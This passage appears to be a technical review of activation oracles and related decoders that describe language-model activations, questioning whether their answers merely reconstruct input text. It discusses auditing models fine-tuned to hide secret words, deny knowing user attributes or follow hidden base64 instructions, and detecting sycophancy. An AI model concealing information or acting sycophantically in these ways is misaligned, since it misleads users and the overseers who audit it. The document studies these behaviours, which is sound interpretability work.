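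The decoder can't have copied this from the user's message, because the researchers used the same requests for every persona. But the system prompt came before that message, so attention could have carried Shannon's name into the window. The decoder could then have supplied information theory from its own knowledge, as with the Seven Seas in the pirate example.

GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because it never saw the system prompt that Llama had processed. A reader with the system prompt would not have needed to infer anything. The result therefore shows only that a decoder can help someone who has the activations but not the system prompt, which is an unusual situation.

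### The same phrase after different problems

Jakkli and colleagues designed several tests in which they expected input reconstruction not to help. They described the tests in a March 2026 post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, and later in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. The target model was Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. They used the publicly released Activation Oracle for this model, with activations from the middle layer.

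In one test, researchers wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one missing information. For example, the complete version of one problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gives only its floor area. Qwen's reasoning about the incomplete problems was visibly confused, so the researchers collected 54 neutral phrases from the reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which don't reveal whether the problem is complete. They gave the decoder the activations for each phrase and asked whether Qwen was missing any information.

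They also ran Qwen on the incomplete problems but replaced its phrase with the exact words it had written for the complete versions. This kept the words in the window the same and changed everything before them.

| Problem Qwen was solving | Source of the phrase in the window | Decoder reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reasoning about the complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning about the incomplete problem | 78% |
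| Incomplete | Reasoning about the complete problem | 57% |

When the phrase was the same, the decoder classified the complete and incomplete problems the same way in 53 of 54 cases. Changing the phrase while Qwen worked on the incomplete problem had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 78% to 57%. According to the detailed results, the decoder never correctly identified what was missing, although the post's summary reports one success. Its reports of missing information in the complete problems were all hallucinations.

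The failure suggests that the decoder relied mostly on the few words in the window and used neither the earlier text nor Qwen's confusion. It is not evidence that the decoder reconstructs the full input, because a decoder that recovered the whole problem from the activations would have passed this test.

It's also unclear whether the activations contained the answer in a usable form. Qwen may not represent a missing length at the words "No, because it's a", especially when the researchers inserted those words from a more confident piece of reasoning. Nobody trained a probe on these activations to check. Bauer and colleagues, who later adapted the test, warn that the task may be impossible for a decoder.

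### Arithmetic answers and sycophancy

In another test, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen arithmetic problems with its chain of thought switched off, so that it had to answer immediately. Before Qwen wrote anything, they asked the decoder what number Qwen was about to produce. They tried giving the decoder activations from the whole prompt and from only the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The correct answers to four published examples are −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When asked whether the model was about to produce a number, the decoder replied "the number 10" for all four. When asked what answer the model was planning, it gave 12 for two problems and 123456789 for another. It gave the same kind of stock answer even for 1 + 1.

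The longer problems involve nested brackets and remainders, which are hard to work out without written steps, so Qwen's activations may not have contained the right answers. This does not explain why the decoder also failed on 1 + 1. Reliance on the text does not explain that failure either, because with the whole prompt's activations the decoder could have recovered "1 + 1" and done the sum itself. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the decoder may have had a fixed bias towards certain numbers while still ranking the right one highly, though they did not test this rigorously.

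They also tested whether the decoder could detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They took prompts from Scruples, a dataset of everyday ethical disputes, and kept about 200 for which Qwen reliably changed its answer from A to B when a hint revealed the user's preference. The test used 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without. With the hint, Qwen's chain of thought justified answer B without mentioning the user. The researchers asked the decoder questions such as whether the user had influenced the answer, and scored it by AUC.

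AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots how many true cases a detector catches against how many false alarms it raises as its threshold varies. It has a simpler interpretation. Suppose the decoder gives each response a score for how likely it is to be sycophantic. Write s₊ for the score of a randomly chosen sycophantic response and s₋ for that of a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Then

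AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 means that every sycophantic response scores higher than every other response.

Given activations for the whole of Qwen's turn, the decoder had an AUC of 0.60. At most other positions it did little better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.55 when it had to predict whether Qwen would answer A or B using only the tokens just before the answer. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77 on the sycophancy question, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so that score is probably too high.

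Twenty prompts are too few for a precise estimate. If each contributed one score, an AUC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value could easily be 0.5 or above 0.8. The design also confounds sycophancy with the choice of answer, because Qwen always answered B with the hint and A without it. The probe may have learned to recognize arguments for B instead of sycophancy, so its score is weak evidence of what a decoder could have found.

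### Why a model is about to backtrack

A reasoning model backtracks when it interrupts its chain of thought to check or change something. Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 chains of thought on arithmetic problems and used a language model to find places where Qwen backtracked. They kept 2,300 cases in which the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The decoder received a few tokens from around the point where Qwen backtracked, such as the last five before it, or only "Wait" and the full stop before that word. It had to say whether the model was missing information, uncertain or considering alternatives, and if so, to give details.

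A grader judged 230 of the answers, about 10%, to be both correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 100, or 5% of all the answers. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because the researchers did not measure how often the decoder would be right when given activations from an unrelated problem.

The decoder's weaknesses explain only part of the low score. In one of the published cases, Qwen reaches the result −4006 and continues, "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." Its activations may not encode any specific doubt at that point, in which case an accurate answer would be too vague to count as correct. Qwen also picks each word partly at random, so it may have written "Wait" by chance and generated a reason afterwards.

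Jakkli and colleagues compared the decoder with two text-only baselines. A language model that saw only the words in the window got 0 of 181 cases right, while one that also saw the user's prompt got 51 (28%). They write that the decoder did better than both. But the decoder's overall rate was only 10%, so the 181 cases were probably ones it had already got right. If so, the comparison favours the decoder, and the prompt and a few words could still explain over a quarter of its successes.

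Vague answers make these results harder to interpret. On a more varied set of maths, physics and logic problems, Claude Opus classified 49.4% of the decoder's answers as vague or generic. An answer like "The model is uncertain about its calculations" would fit almost any maths problem, so a lenient grader could mark it correct even if the decoder had extracted nothing from the activations.

When the decoder gave specific answers, it often invented details. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, it answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", a standard textbook exercise on repeated items. It seems to have recovered the type of problem and filled in a familiar example. The reconstruction that changed the 37th Academy Awards to the 80th had a similar error. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the decoder mentioned fish in a pond and eggs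 laid by hens, so it seems to have recovered almost nothing in that case.

#### Changing the reason for backtracking

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers took cases the decoder had answered correctly and introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, keeping the words in the window the same. If the decoder was reading Qwen's reason for backtracking, its answer should have changed to match the new reason. After many of the edits, Qwen either didn't backtrack or backtracked for an unrelated reason, which left 15 usable cases.

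| Decoder's answer after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed correctly, restating a word from just before the window | 8 |
| Did not change | 5 |
| Changed, but gave the wrong reason | 2 |

In one case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original version, it used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the decoder answered that Qwen was exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, Qwen checked only the last digit, and the decoder answered that Qwen was uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". The window covered only the full stop and "Wait" in both versions, but in the edited version the sentence before the window mentioned "the units digit".

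This shows that the decoder can use information from outside the window, which it mostly failed to do with the incomplete problems. But that information was the text immediately before the window, so the simplest explanation is that attention carried those words forward and the decoder recovered them.

A decoder that read Qwen's actual reason might have given the same answers, because models often backtrack on what they have just written. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that restating a nearby word may be the easiest way to give the right reason, and that they did not screen the edited versions for this. A more informative edit would change something far back in the reasoning and keep the last few sentences the same. The result is suggestive at best, since there were only 15 cases, all chosen because the decoder had succeeded before the edit.

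### Where the decoder did better than a text reader

Jakkli and colleagues also found tasks on which the decoder outperformed a language model that read the words in the window. The decoder predicted the preceding tokens in a chain of thought with an F1 score of 45%, compared with 20% for the language model. F1 measures overlap and penalizes both missing and extra words. For the following tokens, the scores were 38% and 30%.

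Predicting the preceding tokens is input reconstruction, and it was part of the decoder's training. The decoder's lead on this task shows that activations carry earlier text and that the decoder can turn it back into words. Its smaller lead on the following tokens could have the same source, because a decoder that has recovered some of the earlier text has more information than a reader who sees only the window.

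In a multiple-choice version of the backtracking task, the decoder chose the right reason from four options 66% of the time, while a language model that saw only words such as ". Wait" scored 47%. With only 15 questions, this is a difference of about three correct answers. The language model's score is well above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that some answers could be inferred from the questions or options.

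The most interesting positive result came from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept of a pirate and varied its strength from 0 to 1. At 0.15, Qwen's reply to a question about its day was almost the same as without steering, and a language model given the reply detected no change. The decoder's output, however, described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Qwen's reply did not start with "Ahoy, matey!" until the strength reached 0.5.

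Input reconstruction can't explain this answer, because the text didn't mention pirates or the sea. But the decoder may have detected the added vector itself, which would be much easier than reading a plan that Qwen had formed from its input. The demonstration also used only one concept. To rule out the possibility that the decoder tends to mention the sea in general, researchers would need to repeat the test with other concepts and compare the answers with those for unsteered activations.

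Bersia and Gaintseva got a similar result when they had their Taboo models write controlled or uninformative text. None of the replies revealed the secret word, but a decoder trained on the original model still often recovered it from models trained to give hints. It did worse on models trained to refuse. Narrow fine-tuning may be easy to detect for the same reason as steering. Jakkli and colleagues cite research suggesting that models fine-tuned for such tests behave as if someone had added a strong constant vector to their activations.

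### How scoring and window size affect the results

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues replied to some of these findings in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The group included Adam Karvonen, who led the original work on Activation Oracles, and Neel Nanda, who supervised Jakkli's project.

#### Accuracy and AUC

Their main objection is that Qwen-based decoders tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions, which can keep accuracy at chance. Suppose the score is the amount by which the decoder favours "Yes" over "No", and three sycophantic responses score −1, −2 and −4 while three non-sycophantic responses score −3, −5 and −6. All the scores are negative, so the decoder answers "No" six times and its accuracy is 50%. But if each sycophantic response is paired with each non-sycophantic one, the sycophantic response scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

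On a sycophancy task that used activations from the chain of thought, the original decoder had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. Asking whether a response was "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" could change accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stayed fairly stable.

Bauer and colleagues conclude that the near-chance sycophancy result was largely an artefact of the decoder's bias towards answering "No". However, Jakkli and colleagues had also reported AUC, and theirs was only 0.60. The bias could have lowered that AUC if they calculated it from the yes/no answers, because a decoder that always answers "No" gives every example the same score and gets 0.5, but not if they used continuous scores. They do not specify which they used. The two teams may also have got different results because they used different models, questions or examples, or because 20 prompts gave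 an unreliable estimate.

The AUC of 0.83 shows that the decoder's scores contain information about sycophancy, but not where that information came from. The decoder may have recovered a revealing passage from the chain of thought. Scoring a text-only baseline in the same way would help show whether it did.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* supports reading the decoder's scores instead of its written answer when a task has a fixed list of possible answers. On the secret-word task, scoring each candidate word directly was more accurate than free text for all four decoders tested, and it separated correct from incorrect answers better than any other method. Asking a decoder to state its confidence as a number was useless for all four.

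Open-ended answers have no such list, so Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers and trusting those that agree. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer, for example if a decoder always answers 10. And agreement doesn't show whether the decoder read the answer from the target's computation or worked it out from recovered text.

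#### Window size

Bauer and colleagues also argue that very short windows make decoders look worse than they are. They asked decoders why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and graded the answers for correctness out of 5.

| Tokens in the window | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 2.10 |

With activations from 20 tokens, the decoder did about as well as Qwen3-8B did when given the full text and asked the same question, and with 50 it did better. The decoder also hallucinated less often as the number of activations increased. Bauer and colleagues think the relevant information is spread over dozens of tokens or more.

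This is a reasonable criticism of the backtracking test, in which Jakkli and colleagues used windows of only a few tokens. But it doesn't explain the weak sycophancy result, because the decoder received Qwen's whole turn in that test. Even the best score in the table is only 2.10 out of 5.

A longer window also gives the decoder more text to recover. Fifty activations contain traces of 50 words, which may include the calculation that Qwen is about to question. The score could have improved from 1.26 to 2.10 because the decoder was reading Qwen's doubts or because it was reconstructing more of the passage. Jakkli and colleagues chose short windows to keep informative words out, so window length is a trade-off between giving the decoder enough activations and preventing it from answering from the text.

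The decoder's lead over the text-only model with 50 tokens is more relevant, because that model had the full text. But only the decoder was trained on questions of this kind, which may explain its lead.

### AObench and the activation-sensitivity test

Bauer and colleagues assembled 11 tests into AObench, a benchmark they intended to be as robust as possible to input reconstruction. The right-hand column of this table gives an assessment of whether a decoder could do well by recovering the target's input text and answering from that.

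| Test | What the decoder has to do | Could recovered text be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers for the same words from different contexts | Yes, if it includes the earlier text |
| Missing information | Notice that a problem lacks a key fact when the target has not | Yes, if it includes the whole problem |
| Sycophancy | Detect sycophantic responses | Partly, if it includes the user's opinion |
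| Taboo | Name the secret word of a fine-tuned model | Only if the model gave hints |
| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the system prompt | Yes |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the target's answer to an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning | Partly, by continuing the reasoning |
| Number prediction | Name the numbers in an equation from the equation's activations | Yes |
| Domain confusion | Identify the subject of the problem | Yes |
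| Backtracking | Predict whether the target is about to revise its reasoning | Partly |
| Hallucination | Avoid inventing details | Yes |
| Vagueness | Give concrete answers about the target's reasoning | Yes |

Several of these tests are still useful for other reasons, since a decoder that can't tell a puzzle about ice cubes from one about hens is not much use. But a higher total score on AObench, like the one Bauer and colleagues report for their retrained decoders, is not by itself evidence that a decoder relies less on reconstruction. The number test is also easier than the one by Jakkli and colleagues, because it includes numbers already present in the equation.

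Bauer and colleagues consider the activation-sensitivity test particularly promising. They run the target on two texts that begin differently but end in the same words, give the decoder only the activations for the shared words, and check whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. In the pirate example, the target could process "What color is the sky?" once after "Be a pirate" and once after "Be a wizard".

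A decoder that reads only the words in the window would get the same information both times and fail. A decoder that ignores the activations and answers from the question and its own knowledge would also fail. Passing therefore shows that the decoder uses information in the activations beyond the visible words.

A test that changes only the earlier text doesn't show that the decoder reads anything the target model has computed from that text. A decoder could pass by recovering the word "pirate" from one set of activations and "wizard" from the other. To rule this out, researchers have to keep the entire text the same and either change the model, as Torrielli and colleagues did with three secret words, or change the activations directly through steering.

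A decoder could also pass by inventing a different false detail for each text, since the answers only have to differ. Researchers can catch this by checking each answer against its own context, or by testing whether a reader can match the answers to the right texts. If the decoder samples its answers at random, researchers also need to know how much the answers vary when it receives the same activations twice.

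Bauer and colleagues recommend building new tests from tasks that an ideal decoder could solve but that are hard for a model that reads only the text. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published nine such tasks in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. GPT-5.2 fell short on all nine when it read chains of thought that differed from the examples used to develop the methods.

But a language model can fail to find an answer that is in the text. On these tasks, simple classifiers based on word counts often did better than language models, though both had access only to the text. Jakkli and colleagues kept only the 5% of backtracking answers that a language model could not get from the text. For the same reason, a reader that knew what to look for may have been able to get some of these from the words.

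## What happens when the training data are changed

The tests described so far check a finished decoder for input reconstruction. Researchers can also change the training data to make reconstruction harder or to reward other ways of answering more strongly.

### Activation masking in LatentQA

In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues use activation masking. In some training examples, they withhold the control's activations so that the decoder can't read the control's words directly. The target model still processes the control, so masking doesn't change the target's computation.

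How much this hides depends on which of LatentQA's three kinds of window an example uses. In the pirate example, a control window includes the activation at "pirate". A window with the stimulus and the completion leaves out the control, but if the completion is "It be blue, matey!", a decoder that recovers "matey" can guess the rest. Only a stimulus window removes every visible hint, leaving the decoder with just what attention has carried forward from the control.

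Masking doesn't change the label. o1-preview wrote the label from the dialogue, so "Like a pirate" is the right answer whichever activations the decoder gets. Training with masking therefore still rewards reconstruction, but the decoder has to reconstruct text outside the window, which is harder. A decoder that instead detects Llama's preparations to talk like a pirate gets no extra reward, because the label stays the same even when Llama ignores its instructions.

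Training on masked examples may still help. Without them, a decoder could lower its loss by reading embeddings and never learn to use the less obvious content of later activations. In early experiments, Pan and colleagues found that decoders trained on a naively built dataset often failed to generalize. They describe three design decisions as important for fixing this: masking, the mix of windows, and completions that follow the control more faithfully. But the main text of the conference version gives no scores for a decoder trained without masking, so it doesn't show how much masking contributed.

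Decoders trained on this data can become good at recovering a hidden instruction. In the test with 25 hard personas, where the window covered only the user's message, accuracy was 12% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, 88% with 3 billion parameters and 92% with 8 billion. The target and decoder grew together, so the improvement could come from the target carrying the persona forward more clearly or from the decoder extracting it better.

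### Why training on text prediction helped

Karvonen and colleagues found that training Activation Oracles on the text-prediction task improved them, in most cases, on tests where the text doesn't contain the answer, even though the task seems to work against the purpose of masking. In half of the task's 600,000 examples, the label is earlier text, so on those examples the loss rewards only input reconstruction. If reconstruction were only harmful, the task should have made the decoders worse on these tests.

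One experiment compared a copy of the target without decoder training, a decoder trained only on LatentQA, one trained on LatentQA and the yes/no questions, and one trained on the full mixture, which adds text prediction. The tests included PersonaQA, classification questions on new subjects, and three kinds of models with secrets: the Taboo models, models that assume the user's gender but deny knowing it, and models that follow an instruction hidden in the prompt in base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. The decoder trained on the full mixture did best on ten of the twelve combinations of target model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best on the other two.

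The benefit of the added data varied considerably. On Qwen3-8B, the decoder trained only on LatentQA did poorly on Taboo and PersonaQA, and the added data led to large gains. On the secret-keeping models based on Gemma and Llama, a decoder trained only on LatentQA already did about as well as the best earlier methods for inspecting a model's internals.

The choice of window could matter as much as the amount of training data. With activations from the whole prompt, the Gemma decoder trained on the full mixture named the Taboo word 21% of the time. The decoder trained only on LatentQA, with 936,000 fewer examples, did about as well when it received only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

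The added data also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the weights. On the gender test, the LatentQA decoder scored 91% at its best learning rate but only 65% at the next best. The full-mixture decoder's score was fairly stable at all but the highest rate. Comparing the two decoders at only one learning rate could therefore exaggerate the benefit of more varied data.

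#### The comparison at 400,000 examples

Adding a dataset increases both the variety and the amount of training data. To separate these effects, Karvonen and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B decoder on 400,000 examples from LatentQA and the yes/no questions, and another on 400,000 examples from the full mixture. The second set contained 240,000 text-prediction examples and only 160,000 from the other two sources. The decoder trained on the mixture still did better on most measures. A decoder trained on all one million examples did best overall, so the amount of data also mattered.

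However, text-prediction labels are much longer than yes/no labels. By the earlier estimates of label length, the set of 400,000 with text prediction contained roughly two to four times as many label tokens as the other set of 400,000, so some of the gain may come from this extra training signal instead of from variety.

The comparison also combines predicting earlier tokens with predicting later ones, so it's unclear whether the reconstruction examples were what helped. Only the decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 predicted earlier tokens alone, and its score on open-ended PersonaQA questions did not measurably improve. On a yes/no version of PersonaQA, the full mixture clearly beat LatentQA alone on all four models, including Haiku, but the full mixture also trained the decoders to answer yes or no.

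#### Practice at reading activations

One of the paper's co-authors attributes the benefit of text prediction to a bottleneck. Writing out a passage is trivial for a model that can read it, but doing so from activations alone is hard enough to be useful practice. The decoder has to learn how the target model's activations correspond to words, and it can use this skill on other tasks. The co-author is unsure how much more improvement this approach can produce, since it works by making an easy task artificially hard.

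This explanation would also account for success on tests where the prompt doesn't contain the answer. If fine-tuning leaves a trace of "moon" in a model's activations, those activations may resemble ones from a text about the moon. A decoder that has learned to reconstruct the text that produced the activations would then mention the moon, even though the prompt does not.

A test of fine-tuned models in *Activation Oracles* fits this account. The researchers fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice, with ordinary conversations as half of the data. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original version a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The decoder received the differences for the first ten tokens and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"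 For a model trained on risky financial advice, it identified the financial subject, although the only text was the request for a joke.

An auditing agent that used the decoder's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, the score for roughly identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. This matched the score of a specialized method that needed tuning for each task. The decoder had never trained on differences between activations, so it may have treated them as if they came from an ordinary text about finance.

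None of this resolves the concern raised by Jakkli and colleagues about how to interpret a correct answer. When the input text does contain the answer, a decoder trained more on recovering text is better able to answer by reconstructing it. The same training can therefore improve results on planted secrets while making the decoder's answers about ordinary prompts harder to interpret.

Some of the twelve combinations in the ablation use classification questions, such as whether a headline is about Barack Obama. The text contains the answer, so better reconstruction could explain the whole improvement on these questions. A decoder could also, in principle, recover the base64 string from the activations and decode it. Reconstruction can't explain the gains on Taboo and PersonaQA in this way, because the prompts don't contain those answers.

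### Questions about what the model writes next

*Building Better Activation Oracles* keeps text prediction but replaces LatentQA's questions. Bauer and colleagues think the answers to those questions are often hard to retrieve from activations, so training on them rewards little beyond reconstruction. It may also reward guessing when the relevant information isn't present. They also object that the questions concern details of a user's prompt instead of the target's own reasoning, and that o1 is now outdated.

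Minimizing the loss on such labels could encourage the decoder to guess. Suppose four personas are equally likely and the activations don't reveal which one applies. The decoder minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability of 0.25. When it has to write an answer, it picks one and is wrong three times out of four. If many labels share a generic phrase, such as "a calm, guiding approach", the decoder can also lower its loss by making that phrase more likely, which would produce vague answers.

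To build the new dataset, Bauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 chains of thought that the target model had written. Claude split each one into an earlier and a later part and wrote a question about the later part. They told Claude to make the question hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations for that text. The decoder receives activations from the earlier part and trains on Claude's answer.

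In an invented example, Qwen is working out a train's average speed and has written that the train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours on the way out, at 72 km/h, and the same distance in 3 hours on the way back, at 60 km/h. Claude splits the text there. In the later part, Qwen averages the two speeds to get 66 km/h, then notices the mistake and divides the total distance by the total time to get about 65.5 km/h. The question is "How will the model first combine the two speeds?", and the label is that it takes their simple average. Someone who reads only the earlier part can think of both methods but can't tell which one Qwen will try first, whereas Qwen's activations at "60 km/h" may already favour one.

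The activations can help more when Qwen's choice is more settled. If Qwen would start with the simple average in 95% of continuations from this point, a decoder that detects this tendency can reach an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a reader who considers both methods equally likely. If Qwen would do so in only 60% of continuations, the best possible loss is 0.67, so reading the activations gives almost no advantage. A good training question therefore needs a continuation that the target has largely settled on but that a reader can't predict. Claude has to guess when this is true, because it has only the text.

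The labels improve on LatentQA's because they depend on what the target model did. If Qwen had divided the total distance by the total time straight away, the label would have been different.

But the formal argument about reconstruction also applies to labels about behaviour, so a decoder could still recover the earlier text and continue it as Qwen would. This is harder than recovering "Be a pirate" and paraphrasing it.

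Claude's questions may also be easier to answer from the text than intended. For evaluations, Bauer and colleagues recommend testing whether a text-only model can answer the questions, but they describe no such filter for their training questions. They warn that language models are not very good at writing or judging questions for decoders, and advise researchers to read the data themselves. The chains of thought they used came disproportionately from mathematics, which they consider a probable weakness.

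#### Text prediction on the target's own writing

Bauer and colleagues also switched the passages used for text prediction from web pages to on-policy text, in this case the target's own chains of thought. They did this because predicting the next words of a web page requires information about the preceding text but little about what the target was computing. In on-policy text, the target generated the later tokens itself, so its activations are more likely to contain information about them.

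Switching to on-policy text makes less difference when the labels are earlier tokens, because those labels are still text that the target model has already processed. The switch may also help the decoder reconstruct that text, since training on chains of thought gives it more practice at recovering such writing.

### What improved on AObench

Bauer and colleagues measured the effect of each change on AObench, their set of 11 tests, using a score adjusted for chance. They trained each decoder on 50 million tokens. The scores below for individual data changes come from three training runs with different random seeds.

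| Training recipe | AObench score | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Activation Oracle recipe | 0.244 | |
| Only the text-prediction passages replaced with on-policy text | 0.274 | 0.030 |
| Only the LatentQA questions replaced | 0.310 | 0.066 |
| Full recipe, including changes to layers and injection strength | 0.435 | 0.191 |

The new questions produced the largest gain of any single step. On-policy text produced a small gain, but Bauer and colleagues call the comparison imperfect because the new questions also come from on-policy text. Training on the questions may therefore already provide some of the benefit of training on the on-policy passages.

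The separate gains from the two data changes add up to 0.096, about half of the total gain behind the score of 0.435. The rest comes from other changes and from how all the changes interact. Reading from layer 22 instead of layer 18 improved the score by 0.025, and reading from layers 21 to 25 together improved it further. Doubling the strength of the injected activations had a small effect.

Much of the practical improvement was in how specific the answers were. The chance-adjusted specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205 with the full recipe, mostly because of the new questions and the extra layers. Hallucinations became more common when Bauer and colleagues first added the new questions. They attribute this to the decoder making more specific claims that could be false. Apart from that setback, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose steadily, from 68.8% to 84.6%.

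These gains make a decoder more useful, but better reconstruction of the input could produce all of them. The hallucination score averages four tests: avoiding obvious errors, identifying the subject of a problem, noticing missing information, and naming the numbers in an equation. A decoder could do well on all four by recovering more of the text. Reconstruction also makes answers more specific, because a decoder that recovers "180 km in 2.5 hours" can mention the train instead of describing the model as uncertain about a calculation.

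The activation sensitivity result is more informative. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test, so the new decoders use more information beyond the visible words, although that information could still be the earlier text.

The new training data also resemble the benchmark, since many AObench tests concern chains of thought and both data changes give the decoder more practice with them. A decoder trained on reasoning about trains and equations should do better on these tests even if it still answers by reconstructing the input. To find out whether the new questions reduce reconstruction, researchers could train a text-only copy of the target on the same questions. If the copy answered them as well as the decoder, the questions would not prevent reconstruction.

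### Changes with mixed results

Other changes to training were less successful. Bauer and colleagues trained decoders directly on the chain-of-thought tasks that Ivanova and colleagues had published. The decoders consistently matched linear probes, which are much simpler, but never significantly outperformed them. The decoders may have learned to extract the same signal as the probes. If so, they read no more from the activations than probes do, and their advantage is that they can also answer other questions.

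The order of the training data made little difference. Bauer and colleagues tried one pass with 90% text prediction and 10% questions, followed by another with the proportions reversed. They hoped the decoder would first learn to read activations and then to answer more specifically, but performance didn't meaningfully improve. When they trained on one task at a time, the decoder forgot the others, so they recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks. Giving the decoder activations from a random subset of positions, instead of a single position or an unbroken run, had no significant effect.

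They found that the loss on text prediction falls very reliably with more training, but warn that this doesn't always make the decoder more capable, because it may only be learning surface statistics of the text. Most of the improvement on their tests appeared in the first 10% of training. This result fits the idea that text prediction gives the decoder useful practice at reading activations, but that further gains in reconstruction help less with other tasks. It is somewhat at odds with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that one million examples worked better than 400,000, although the two groups used different tests and training data.

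Bauer and colleagues also tried to train already-trained decoders further, using judgements of their answers. One method was direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. The results were unstable, and the decoders often collapsed into a narrow range of answers. The language model that judged the answers had trouble telling good ones from bad, even with explicit criteria.

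The other method was reinforcement learning, in which the decoder generates answers, a judge rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. One criterion, the swap test, was whether the answer changed when the decoder received activations from a meaningfully different context. The others were whether the answer was specific and falsifiable, added insight, avoided clear errors and followed instructions. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, and Bauer and colleagues are not confident that the resulting decoder is more useful. They still consider reinforcement learning promising and identify the judge's unreliability as the main obstacle.

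The swap test would not discourage reconstruction even with a reliable judge, because a decoder can pass it by recovering the different earlier texts, just as it can pass the activation-sensitivity test. The reward penalizes only a decoder that gives the same answer in both contexts, like the one that kept answering 10 in Jakkli and colleagues' arithmetic test.

To discourage reconstruction, a reward could give credit only for correct answers that a text-only copy of the target gets wrong. But the decoder would then also get no credit for results it actually reads from the activations if the copy can work them out from the text.

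## Training targets that are not written from the input text

Bauer and colleagues based their labels on what the target model wrote next, but Claude still produced those labels by reading text. Other researchers take the training signal from the target model itself, either by using its activations as the values to match or by measuring its behavior. One group accepts that decoders recover text and explicitly trains a decoder to do so.

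### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders, which Torrielli and colleagues applied to Taboo models, need no questions or answers for training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The decoder describes a single activation in a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor trained with it rebuilds the activation from that description alone.

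Write h for the activation, scaled to length 1, z for the description and R(z) for the rebuilt activation. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The size of this loss depends on how much activations vary in the first place, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If outputting the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

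The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The decoder can't learn this way because it produces sampled words, so the researchers train it by reinforcement learning. In their versions for open models, the decoder writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

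Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations removes one fault of the LatentQA labels, which mention superiority regardless of how Llama processed the instruction about "triumphant hubris". The autoencoder is rewarded for mentioning superiority only if the word helps to reconstruct the vector that Llama computed.

#### Summaries at the start

Training still starts with text-derived labels. Without further training, a copy of the target model produces nonsense when it describes activations. In some early runs that started from such a copy, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even though the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore fine-tune both models on summaries first.

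Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries from passages cut off at random points. It was prompted for the four or five features a language model would most rely on to predict the next words. The decoder then learned to produce the summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learned the reverse mapping.

One passage, about a 1519 purge at the Korean court, breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing and that the passage is a formal historical narrative. Claude had not seen the activation, and anyone who read the passage could have written much the same summary. Like o1-preview's labels, the summary is a guess, based on the text, about how the target model processes it.

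After this stage the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions still have the style of Claude's summaries after reinforcement learning, with short paragraphs under topic headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases and say they did not study these carefully.

#### Why restating the input works

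The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off at the layer the activation came from, so it starts with the same layers that computed the activation from the input text. If the description repeated the text word for word, the reconstructor could repeat that computation and rebuild the activation almost perfectly.

Reconstructing the input text works well for an autoencoder because the vector encodes much of that text. A description that reports only a computed result, such as a plan to end a line with "rabbit", omits other information the reconstructor needs, including the text's subject and last few words.

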